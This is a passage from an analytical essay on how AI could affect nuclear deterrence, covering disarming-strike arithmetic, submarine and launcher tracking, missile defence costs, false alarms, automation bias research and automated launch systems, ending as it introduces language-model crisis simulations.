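### Why destroying 95% is not enough

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attack has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6% (0.95^100). If the chance for each launcher rises to 99%, an average of one survives and the chance of destroying all 100 rises to about 37%. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.9% for each launcher.

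This arithmetic treats each launcher's survival as independent of the others, which is unrealistic. A decoy that fools the tracking software in one valley will probably fool it in the next. Suppose instead that the software has a 95% chance of working perfectly, in which case no launcher survives, and a 5% chance of failing completely, in which case all 100 do. Five launchers still survive on average, but the attacker now risks facing the whole force. The attacker would want to know which description was closer to the truth, but as Winter-Levy points out, nobody can test such an attack in advance.

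Strategists also disagree about how many surviving weapons it takes to deter an attack. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would do devastating damage, so destroying the other nine-tenths achieves little. Supporters of the rival "damage limitation" view, which has long guided US policy, argue that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

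In the crisis model, the decision to strike depends heavily on how leaders weigh retaliation. Suppose L is 100 and each launcher has an independent 0.95 probability of being destroyed. If leaders count any retaliation as a loss of 80, F is 79.5, and they would strike only if they thought an enemy attack almost 80% likely. If they count a loss of 1 for each surviving launcher, F is 5, and they would strike if they thought an attack just over 5% likely.

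### Silos and accuracy

Silos stay in one place and satellites can photograph them, so they protect missiles by being hard to destroy rather than hard to find. This protection has weakened. *The New Era of Counterforce*, a 2017 article by the political scientists Lieber and Press, argued that new technology was undermining states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. According to the Belfer Center's summary of the article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017.

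Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, reports a similar trend for American land-based missiles. Two Minuteman III warheads aimed at one Russian silo had a 79% chance of destroying it in 1985 and have about a 96% chance today. If the United States attacked 200 silos this way, about 42 would have survived in 1985 and about eight would survive today. Attackers used to stop at two warheads per silo because the explosions could interfere with later warheads. Press argues that greater accuracy has largely removed this limit. If each warhead has an independent 80% chance of success, three per silo would leave fewer than two of the 200 intact.

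More accurate missiles can also carry less powerful warheads. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of a warhead's explosive power, so a missile that lands half as far from its target needs only an eighth of the power. Pimpale thinks that further gains in accuracy could cut the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders less reluctant to order one.

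Better guidance instruments and fuses account for most of this progress, and little of it depended on AI. Nuclear powers have known for decades that silos are vulnerable, which is one reason they put missiles on submarines and trucks. AI could do more to change F by helping to find those submarines and trucks.

### Finding submarines

Seawater absorbs radio waves, so radar does not work underwater. Sound travels much further, especially at low frequencies, and layers of water at certain depths channel it for hundreds of miles, so navies find submarines mainly by listening. During the Cold War, the United States laid underwater microphones in the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which Soviet submarines had to cross to reach the Atlantic. The microphones gave a submarine's rough position, which aircraft or attack submarines then narrowed down.

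The method worked well enough to show that submarines are not inherently safe. According to the Belfer Center, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. But submarines have become quieter since then, and shipping has made the oceans noisier. Russia and China also keep their missile submarines in defended waters near home. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of Pimpale's argument, quotes a retired US naval intelligence officer who doubted in 2018 that the navy could reliably find even China's fairly noisy submarines.

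Submarines can also be detected in other ways. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the effect fades with the cube of distance, so doubling a detector's range takes eight times the sensitivity. A moving submarine also makes a faint wake that a radar satellite may pick up on the surface, mainly if the submarine is shallow or fast. Lasers on satellites could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but cloud and sea ice block them.

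AI could combine these weak clues. Suppose a patch of ocean has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a submarine. A magnetic reading that is five times as likely with a submarine there as without one raises the chance to only 0.5%. Adding a sound and a wake that are equally strong evidence raises it to 11%, and five such clues raise it to 76%. This would not require better sensors. But the clues have to be independent, and a good decoy could produce several at once. Winter-Levy notes that a navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

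Tracking submarines would also require a very large number of sensors. If an underwater drone could detect a quiet submarine 10 kilometres away, it would cover about 314 square kilometres, so watching 100 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 320,000 drones. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that such drones could track submarines, because they are small, have little power, and can't easily report in real time given the physics of undersea communication. He thinks that even monitoring British and Chinese submarines, which pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

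Slow communication matters because a submarine keeps moving. By Pimpale's figures, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a modern submarine within about 3.6 kilometres. If the attacker loses contact for half an hour, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area almost twice as large as one such weapon covers. After two hours, the area is about thirty times as large as the weapon covers. An attacker would therefore need to follow every submarine almost continuously. Crews can make this difficult by leading a pursuing drone past friendly warships and sensors.

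Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could ruin the attack. He cites Tom Stefanick, who studied how submarines and the forces hunting them might respond to each other's new technology and expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. Press expects hiding to become harder as AI learns from more recordings. They could both be right for a long time, because submarines could become much easier to find than they are now and still be too hard to find all at once.

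### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on large trucks. In peacetime the trucks mostly stay in garrisons, where a surprise attack could hit them without having to track them. In a crisis they drive out and hide, which should make them harder to destroy just when fear of an attack is growing. However, the other side may mistake this dispersal for preparation to strike.

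The best-known attempt to hunt mobile missiles was the coalition's campaign against Iraq's Scud launchers during the 1991 Gulf War. Coalition aircraft flew about 215 sorties against the launchers without a confirmed kill, according to *Cyber Weapons and Precision-Guided Munitions* (2017).

Sensors have improved enormously since then. A radar satellite sends out pulses and combines the echoes it collects along its path, which lets it work as if its antenna were far longer than the satellite. This works at night and through cloud. Pimpale reports that even commercial satellites can now image moving trucks. They now pass over a given region about every 30 minutes, so a launcher can hide during each pass and drive in between. The United States plans to begin launching a constellation in 2028 that is meant to watch continuously.

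Recognition software could sort the images. Armies make it easier to train by displaying their weapons in public. Winter-Levy notes that China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. The software could shrink the area an attacker has to search, and therefore the area the attacker has to bombard.

Horowitz's main objection is that an attacker who finds a launcher may still fail to hit it. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and an intercontinental missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. By then the launcher could be up to 20 kilometres away in either direction along the road. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, covering those 40 kilometres takes seven warheads, or 700 for 100 launchers. If the missile came from a nearby submarine and arrived in ten minutes, three warheads per launcher would be enough. Nine convincing decoys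 for each launcher would multiply both totals by ten. An attacker could use fewer warheads by steering them in flight, but the tracking system would then have to keep working while nuclear weapons exploded around its targets.

The defender can also make launchers harder to see. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, just as the mesh in a microwave door keeps the radiation in, and cloth on top blocks cameras. Pimpale thinks a country could build such covers within months, and that an attacker might respond with satellites that detect exhaust fumes leaking through the mesh. The defender would then need sealed tunnels or electric trucks, which would cost much more. The launchers could then no longer hide cheaply on ordinary roads, which is the main advantage of being mobile.

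*Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) studied a proposed American system of radar satellites. Li concluded that China's launchers might not survive an attack by the huge US arsenal, but that fairly simple countermeasures could stop the satellites from tracking them persistently. AI and cheaper satellites have since helped the side searching for launchers. Most of the countermeasures still work, although a country that learned too late that it needed them could be vulnerable for several months.

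### Stopping or delaying retaliation

Even an attacker who knew where every weapon was would have to hit the silos before the defender launched the missiles in them. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time the defender has to detect the launch, warn its leaders, wait for their decision and send the order. Pimpale estimates that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the situation and order a response. Submarines near the coast could fire missiles on low, fast paths that arrive in about ten minutes.

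These submarine missiles do not depend on AI, but an attack of this kind takes a lot of preparation. In 2006, Lieber and Press modelled a surprise American strike on Russia. According to Pimpale's summary, the strike needed 2,890 warheads for 799 aim points, and the United States would have had to keep extra submarines at sea without arousing suspicion. If Russia had noticed, it could have dispersed its launchers and sent out its own submarines, and the plan would have failed before the strike began.

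AI could help an attacker most by finding flaws in the software of nuclear command and control. The American network has more than 150 systems, many of them old. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten command and control, but also the hardest to assess. An attacker would probably need lasting access to the enemy's network, which the enemy might detect and treat as the start of an attack. The attacker also could not test its malware on the real network, and a replica would help only to the extent that the attacker already knew the real network's secrets.

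Even if an attacker cut off the enemy's leaders, their forces might still retaliate. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch authority if its leaders were dead. Hacking is therefore more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it. Delay would help an attacker against silos, which its warheads can reach quickly, but a submarine that escapes can still fire hours later.

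### Intercepting the survivors

Missile defence could reduce F without a perfect first strike, because the country that struck first could shoot down the few missiles fired in return. The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of stopping a warhead. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance to about 96%, if they fail independently, but the interceptors could then engage only 11 warheads, and one surviving submarine could fire many more.

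Decoys make the task harder because space has no air to slow light objects down, so a balloon can travel alongside a warhead. Software may learn to tell them apart, but the other side chooses how its decoys look and can mislead anyone who watches its tests.

Pimpale bases his case on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of adding a weapon with the cost of countering it. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. A rival can then defeat the defence by building more missiles, since each dollar it spends forces the other side to spend ten. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the ratio would reverse and the rival would run out of money first.

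These prices are illustrative, and the example depends on a hundredfold fall in the cost of an interceptor. Pimpale's own forecast is that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, which would make an interceptor cost $1 million, the same as a missile. The defence would also need several shots at each warhead, and one missile can carry several warheads. Even at $100,000 per interceptor, four shots at each of three warheads would cost $1.2 million, more than the missile. A rocket that carries many small interceptors could improve the defence's cost ratio, but decoys would worsen it.

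Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases any warheads or decoys. But the interceptors keep moving, so most of them are on the wrong side of the planet at any given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. If a submarine fires ten missiles from the same place, the defence needs roughly ten times as many.

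Pimpale estimates that 100,000 interceptors would cost about $20 billion, assuming $100,000 per interceptor and launch costs of $100 per kilogram. At today's launch price of about $1,600 per kilogram and the interceptor price American officials expected in the 1980s, the total would be roughly $250–310 billion. Winter-Levy cites $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. These figures are for different systems, so they do not directly contradict each other, but their range shows how much the case for missile defence depends on guesses about future prices.

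A rival that cannot get missiles through an enemy's defenses may deliver nuclear weapons another way. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and a state could also smuggle nuclear bombs into an enemy's ports.

### What a large lead in AI could change

Pimpale observes that aerospace companies spend most of their money on intellectual work. At two American rocket companies he examined, research and development accounts for 28–48% of spending, administration for 21–22%, and production for the remaining 31–51%. If AI made all research, development and administration free, total costs would fall by half to two-thirds. A tenfold reduction in total costs would also require production costs to fall by about 70–80%.

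That is possible, because production includes much engineering and paperwork. Pimpale's example is the star tracker, a device that satellites use to measure their orientation. It can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But he concedes that much manufacturing knowledge is unwritten and hard for AI to learn, and that physical experiments take time however good the designer is.

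A lead in AI has to last long enough for a country to build what it has designed. Pimpale estimates that the attacker would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead, but puts the current US lead over China at about seven months. He expects leads to grow once AI does much of its own development. If they do not, China would have similar tools long before the United States finished building its satellites and interceptors.

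Winter-Levy compares how fast AI produces a military advantage with how fast other states adapt. If the advantage arrives much faster than they can adapt, a rival could be vulnerable for a while, as the Soviet Union was when it was slow to make its submarines quieter. A sudden improvement in software for analysing images that the United States already collects could be more dangerous than a huge programme to put 100,000 new interceptors in orbit, because rivals would notice the interceptors but might not notice the better software.

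Forecasts of AI progress may also prove too cautious. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected AI to take about 45 years to do mathematical research. By 2026, Pimpale was reporting that leading models had started to make new discoveries in mathematics. Horowitz accepts that the danger to nuclear forces would be greater if AI, batteries and communications all advanced faster than most experts assume. But progress in mathematics does not show that batteries and communications will advance as quickly, and systems that must stay hidden underwater for months depend on both.

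The danger also differs between countries. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers China the hardest target for the United States because it has its own AI industry and could keep improving its defences. Russia has many more warheads than China but little ability to compete in AI, and small nuclear powers have neither advantage. A country like North Korea could therefore face a serious threat years before China or Russia does.

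A country that fell behind could try to slow its rival's AI programme by force, which is another way a war could start. It could also negotiate, but Pimpale sees little reason for the leading country to sign a treaty that would mainly help the other side.

### When fear of a disarming strike is enough

Even if AI never makes a disarming strike possible, uncertainty about whether it has can alarm the defender while still restraining the attacker. Suppose American and Chinese officials both see a 50% chance that American software can find every Chinese launcher. A president who attacked would be accepting an even chance of nuclear retaliation, so the software gives little reason to strike. But Chinese planners would face an even chance that their launchers no longer deter anyone, which is ample reason to build more missiles.

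In the crisis model, China would then believe that America's F had fallen, and would raise its own estimate of p. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that a state could have more incentive to strike first if it loses confidence in its ability to retaliate. A government that expects to lose its missiles may prefer to use them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a slower version, in which nuclear powers move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Being on such alert also makes false alarms more dangerous.

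States have reacted to such fears before. When the United States deployed a missile-defence system in South Korea to counter the North, China protested strongly that the system might help to distinguish Chinese warheads from decoys. The Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal has grown from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025. Pimpale writes that fear of an American first strike was reportedly one reason for China's shift towards launch on warning. But China already had reason to worry about American accuracy and missile defence, so none of this shows that AI caused the build-up.

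Some responses to this threat are much safer than others. Decoys, mesh tunnels and quieter submarines make an attack less attractive without making the defender quicker to fire, much like the weapons Ellsberg preferred. Launch on warning also makes an attack less attractive, but it leaves leaders only minutes to decide. Winter-Levy adds that launchers driven faster to avoid detection will have more accidents, and that letting lower-ranking commanders authorize a launch also raises the risk of an accident.

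Lieber and Press think instead that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid further nuclear cuts, because cuts leave an attacker with fewer targets while conventional weapons and sensors keep improving. They expect rivals to feel threatened whether or not Washington shows restraint, since conventional forces need the same sensors and precision weapons. This is a fair point about radar satellites, which can follow tanks as well as missile launchers. It is weaker for satellites that scan the ocean with lasers, because those would be useful mainly for hunting submarines. Pimpale expects that building them would lead other nuclear powers to raise their alert levels.

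## Could AI make a crisis escalate through error or haste?

A government can also start a nuclear war because it wrongly believes the other side is about to. The crisis model represents this belief as p, and a mistake that pushes p above the threshold F ÷ L has the same effect as a real threat. AI could raise p by giving leaders false information or by leaving less time to notice the error. It could also lower p, because a reliable warning system reassures leaders when no attack is coming.

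### Where AI enters nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, procedures and people a state uses to detect a nuclear attack and to decide on and order nuclear use. Shanahan, a retired US general who once ran Project Maven, explains that American doctrine divides it into five functions. Force management covers the training, maintenance and supply of nuclear forces, and planning is the preparation of options for using them. Situation monitoring involves watching for attacks and following events abroad. Decision-making covers the assessment and consultation before a leader chooses, and force direction is the execution of the leader's order.

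AI carries little risk in some of this work. Armed forces already use it to predict when equipment will need repair, and Shanahan expects it to be valuable for warhead safety. Most of the worrying proposals concern monitoring, where software might recognise a missile launch sooner than a person could. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that people will stay in control of decisions on nuclear use. Force direction relied on automation long before modern AI. One American system could deliver a launch order to distant commanders by itself once a person had activated it.

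Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. American officials have since sounded keener. Salem's news report *STRATCOM* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, said in 2026 that the Pentagon was integrating AI as it modernised nuclear command and control. This leaves open whether any of the AI will go into warning or launch systems. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll expects the first country that harnesses AI responsibly for work including sensing and command and control to gain a "possibly existential advantage", but he also wants to preserve human judgement. The other nuclear powers have said less. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution on AI in nuclear command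 and control, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. All the nuclear-weapon states opposed it or abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore.

Even if a state promises that a human will decide, AI may still shape the information that person relies on. Shanahan worries most about AI in neighbouring systems, such as intelligence databases and conventional sensors, because nuclear decision-makers may not know it is there. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports, and a colleague might copy the summary into a briefing for the president without mentioning the model. The summary could contain an error like the chatbot's false report of nuclear components on a Chinese-flagged ship, which US forces nearly acted on. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

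### False alarms

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly told his superiors that it was a malfunction. The system had shown only five missiles, and Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would begin with far more. Reporting an attack would not have launched anything by itself, since Soviet leaders still had to decide how to respond. But they would have had only minutes, and relations with Washington were very bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

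Petrov's doubt also made statistical sense. Suppose a warning system checks for an attack once an hour, and the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million. The system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 hours without an attack. Over 100 million hours, there would be about 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. Because attacks are so much rarer than false alarms, only about 1% of alarms (99 out of 10,099) would be real.

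The same alarm is far more convincing in a crisis, so a false alarm is most dangerous when leaders already fear an attack. If they already put the chance of attack at one in a thousand, the alarm raises their estimate to about 91%.

AI might reduce false alarms, but this would make each remaining one more believable. Suppose better software cut false alarms from one every 14 months to about one every 114 years (a million hours). Even in peacetime, about half of all alarms would then signal a real attack. A government that strikes when it thinks an attack is more than 30% likely would have waited after an alarm from the old system, but would strike after one from the new system. It might still be safer overall, but only if its leaders remembered that about half of these very rare alarms would be false.

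A second sensor helps much more if its errors are independent. If a radar with the same error rates also reports an attack, the probability that the attack is real rises from 1% to 99%. If the radar detects nothing, the probability falls to about one in 10,000. But if the same AI model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, it may make the same mistake twice, and the second alarm would then add almost no information.

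Developers also have no real nuclear attacks on which to train such software, so they would have to simulate them, as Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. They do have plenty of data from hours without an attack. If the software ran for about 30,000 such hours, or almost three and a half years, without a false alarm, that would be good evidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours. Missile tests also provide some real launches. But neither resembles a war in which the enemy is jamming the sensors and hundreds of conventional missiles are in the air. If engineers did not think to simulate some odd reflection of sunlight, they would not find out how the software handles it until it happened.

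Poor data could bias the software toward predicting war too rarely or too often. In crisis exercises that CSIS ran in 2023, some players argued that a model trained on past crises would rarely predict war, because war is rare. Such a model would raise few false alarms but might miss a real attack. The Soviet Union had the opposite problem with VRYAN, a computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears. Because VRYAN expressed those fears as a number, they could look like independent evidence. That output contributed to a scare in November 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

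### Would people overrule the machine?

Petrov distrusted his computer, but another officer might have trusted it. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and to miss or repeat its errors. In 2003, identification failures in American Patriot missile systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The crews habitually relied on automatic settings, which made the failures worse.

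Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this tendency in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds they played ten more, with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each round. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

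People who knew little about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this. But they counted changes to right and wrong answers alike, so a higher rate does not by itself mean worse judgement. Three-quarters of participants also scored below about 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale of AI background, so the fall to 16% is based on a small group.

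*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguished between responses to good and bad AI advice. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey, who had taken the same test. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%.

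Military training may explain the difference, but the civilians were also much worse at the task. They got 52% right in practice, little better than guessing, while the cadets got 77%, so the civilians had more reason to take advice. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they could not adjust for the test dates. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

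Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in 44–45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. The true rate is probably much lower. If 236 cadets each played five easy rounds and received AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 524 trials. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included trials in which the cadet's first answer was already right and needed no change. Rejecting good advice can still be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* dismissed correct information from the ship's combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

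The test also differs from early warning because participants made ten decisions within minutes, whereas a watch officer may wait years for the first serious alarm. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer in Petrov's position might therefore find it hardest to doubt a system that had been right for twenty years.

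### When conventional war speeds up

AI could hurry nuclear decisions even if no nuclear system used it. A nuclear power that faced an attack as fast as the one on Iran might fear losing its leaders or command posts before it could decide how to respond. Horowitz explains that this fear could push states towards launch on warning, which means retaliating on sensor evidence before any warhead has landed. It could also lead them to give lower-ranking commanders advance authority to launch, as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in some circumstances.

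Both measures make accidents more likely, and the risk from delegation grows with the number of people who can launch. If 20 commanders each have an independent 0.1% chance of launching wrongly during a crisis, the chance that at least one does so is about 2%. Horowitz replies that nuclear planners have always had to consider sudden conventional defeat, so faster conventional war may change less than it seems.

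Some conventional attacks would also look like the start of a nuclear one. Many radars, satellites and communications links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. If a country destroyed one of these radars to protect its bombers, the enemy would lose some of its ability to detect incoming nuclear missiles, as it would at the start of a disarming strike. Suppose the enemy's leaders put p at 5% and think that an attack on the radar is four times as likely if a nuclear strike is coming. Losing the radar then raises p to about 17%. Targeting software could make such attacks more common if its database listed such radars only as air-defence sites, much as the American database still listed the school in Minab as military.

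Hacking could be just as dangerous, because secret access to an enemy's network can make a first strike look safer. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which some teams could exploit a flaw in the enemy's nuclear command network. Many of them did, and in one scenario 11–21% of the teams with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

In a 2020 RAND wargame, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how freely their systems could act in order to signal resolve. This is risky because a commander who lets drones respond on their own as a warning has less chance to stop them. The researchers expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. But the game was exploratory and does not show how often such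 escalation would happen.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* says nobody had properly tested such fears and describes the 2023 exercises as an attempt to do so. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, handled a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups, one that received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities and one that did not know what they were. In the first round, the groups' choices did not differ significantly. Most players in both groups combined diplomacy or economic pressure with other measures, and nobody relied on military force alone.

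This result is reassuring but weak. With about 15 players in each group, even a difference between 3 players out of 15 and 7 out of 14 would not have been statistically significant. The exercise also tested the effect of knowing about a rival's AI, whereas the trouble in RAND's game came from machines that acted quickly. Players who did not know the rival's capabilities worried that its software might misread extra surveillance flights, and they tried harder to communicate through diplomats. CSIS still concludes that not knowing a rival's algorithms increases the danger of escalation once conventional fighting has begun.

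AI could also give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officers need 10 to confirm the launch and brief the leaders, and the order to retaliate takes 5 to send. The leaders have 15 minutes to think. If software cut the confirmation and briefing to 3 minutes, they would have 22. Horowitz expects that the extra time could reduce the pressure to respond hastily to a false warning. It could help only if officers used some of it to check the alarm and the faster process did not produce more errors.

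### Handing over the launch decision

The Soviet Union came close to automating retaliation with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, its sensors would look for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one and Perimeter could not reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Rockets would then fly over the country and transmit the launch order to the surviving forces. In most accounts, then, a person made the final decision, but Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how the system worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

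Such a system could make a crisis less hasty. Leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need its own AI-based version because new missiles leave so little time to respond. But such a system could also mistake a lesser disaster for a full attack. One nuclear explosion during a conventional war that had already cut communications with Moscow could have met both of Perimeter's conditions.

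A state could also use automation to threaten others. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that handing the decision to a computer, which does not fear retaliation, might make such a threat more credible. This resembles a tactic in the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

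In one experiment, people in Britain imagined a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. They first read a vague Russian warning to NATO not to attack the invaders with missiles or strike aircraft, then an explicit threat to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version of the threat, Vladimir Putin would make the decision, while in the other, AI would launch the weapon automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's attack.

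In a survey of 800 members of the public, automating Russia's nuclear threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points and nearly doubled the share who strongly opposed defying Russia, from 10.9% to 20%. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left out a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would have the final say. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but automation no longer made a statistically significant difference to their willingness to defy the threat.

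The 117 members of the British parliament in a third study reacted differently. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether Putin or a computer would decide, but their support for defying Russia was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimate, or may have thought that an unprecedented machine would make it easier to justify backing down.

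The same threat could make a crisis more dangerous for the country that issues it. Russia would want NATO to believe that an attack in Estonia would trigger a launch. But the public in the first survey also thought an accidental launch was more likely, by 13 percentage points, even if NATO did nothing. In the crisis model, this second belief raises p and gives NATO a reason to strike first. The members of parliament did not share this belief to a significant degree.

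In the surveys' scenario, British and American intelligence confirmed that the automatic system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this, since it could secretly keep a way to switch the system off. Its rivals might then dismiss the threat, even though the system could still cause an accident.

### Which states would take the risk?

Horowitz doubts that many states would automate these decisions. Armed forces want weapons they can rely on and control, and leaders like to keep their options open. In 2016 the general in charge of American bombers wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 largely because it would carry nuclear weapons. Horowitz adds that tired, angry or poorly trained people also make fatal mistakes, so keeping machines out is not necessarily safe. Russia is an important exception, because its Poseidon torpedo would carry a nuclear warhead without a crew.

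Horowitz theorized in 2026 that the danger depends on how well people's trust in AI matches its performance, which changes over time. At first, users tend to be overconfident. They may rely on warning software before it is ready, or believe that AI surveillance makes a bold move safe. After some failures, a trust gap develops, in which people still distrust the technology even as it improves. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though faster-firing ones were ready. A nuclear commander might likewise ignore good software that had correctly identified an alarm as false. With enough experience, trust comes to match performance, which Horowitz calls calibration. He expects overconfidence to be the most dangerous of these stages for strategic stability.

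Horowitz predicts that the greatest risks will come from states that fear losing their weapons or leaders in the first minutes of an attack. Such a state may accept unreliable automation to gain speed, while a government confident of its second strike can keep using slower, familiar methods for warning and launch. He names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as states that could be tempted to automate. AI that helps find hidden missiles could therefore make their owner feel vulnerable and so more willing to trust an automatic response.

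The prediction would be weakened if the United States or Britain, which keep missile submarines at sea, automated warning or launch before more vulnerable states did. A better test would follow one country over time. If a state lost confidence in its second strike but responded with decoys and quieter submarines, and kept people in charge of its warning system, the theory would have failed in the kind of case it should explain best. China may provide such a test. It has reportedly moved towards launch on warning partly because it feared an American first strike, yet Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons.

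Russia is an awkward fit for the theory that states automate their nuclear forces when they doubt their ability to strike back. It has a huge arsenal and missile submarines, but it has shown more interest than the United States in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's conventional weakness, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This is plausible, but the theory becomes harder to refute if either a weak second strike or weak conventional forces can explain the same behaviour. Horowitz also expects autocrats to favour automation because they distrust their own officers. North Korea is both autocratic and vulnerable, so its choices could not show which of the two mattered. Researchers would also need to measure each state's confidence in its second strike before looking at its use of AI. Otherwise, they might infer the fear from the automation it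 is supposed to explain.

The idea that experience leads to calibration is easier to test. If it is right, officers who have used a system for years should accept its good advice and reject its bad advice more often than beginners do. The West Point results support half of this, since cadets followed bad advice less often than civilians but apparently did no better with good advice. The finding that people check reliable machines less carefully suggests overconfidence could return once errors become rare. Horowitz thinks a small trust gap may be useful in early warning, because an officer who slightly underrates good software is more likely to check an alarm before passing it on.

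## How do language models behave in simulated nuclear crises?

No nuclear-armed state says it will let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine have said in some form that humans will remain in control, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). But planners usually prepare several courses of action for a leader to compare, and a language model can help write them. If it readily suggests a nuclear threat, the leader may see that option sooner than a human staff would have offered it. A language model can also estimate how likely the enemy is to attack (p in the crisis model), and officers in a hurry may trust the estimate too much. Researchers cannot observe these effects in real nuclear crises, so they test language models in games and with questions about invented crises.

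### The first experiments

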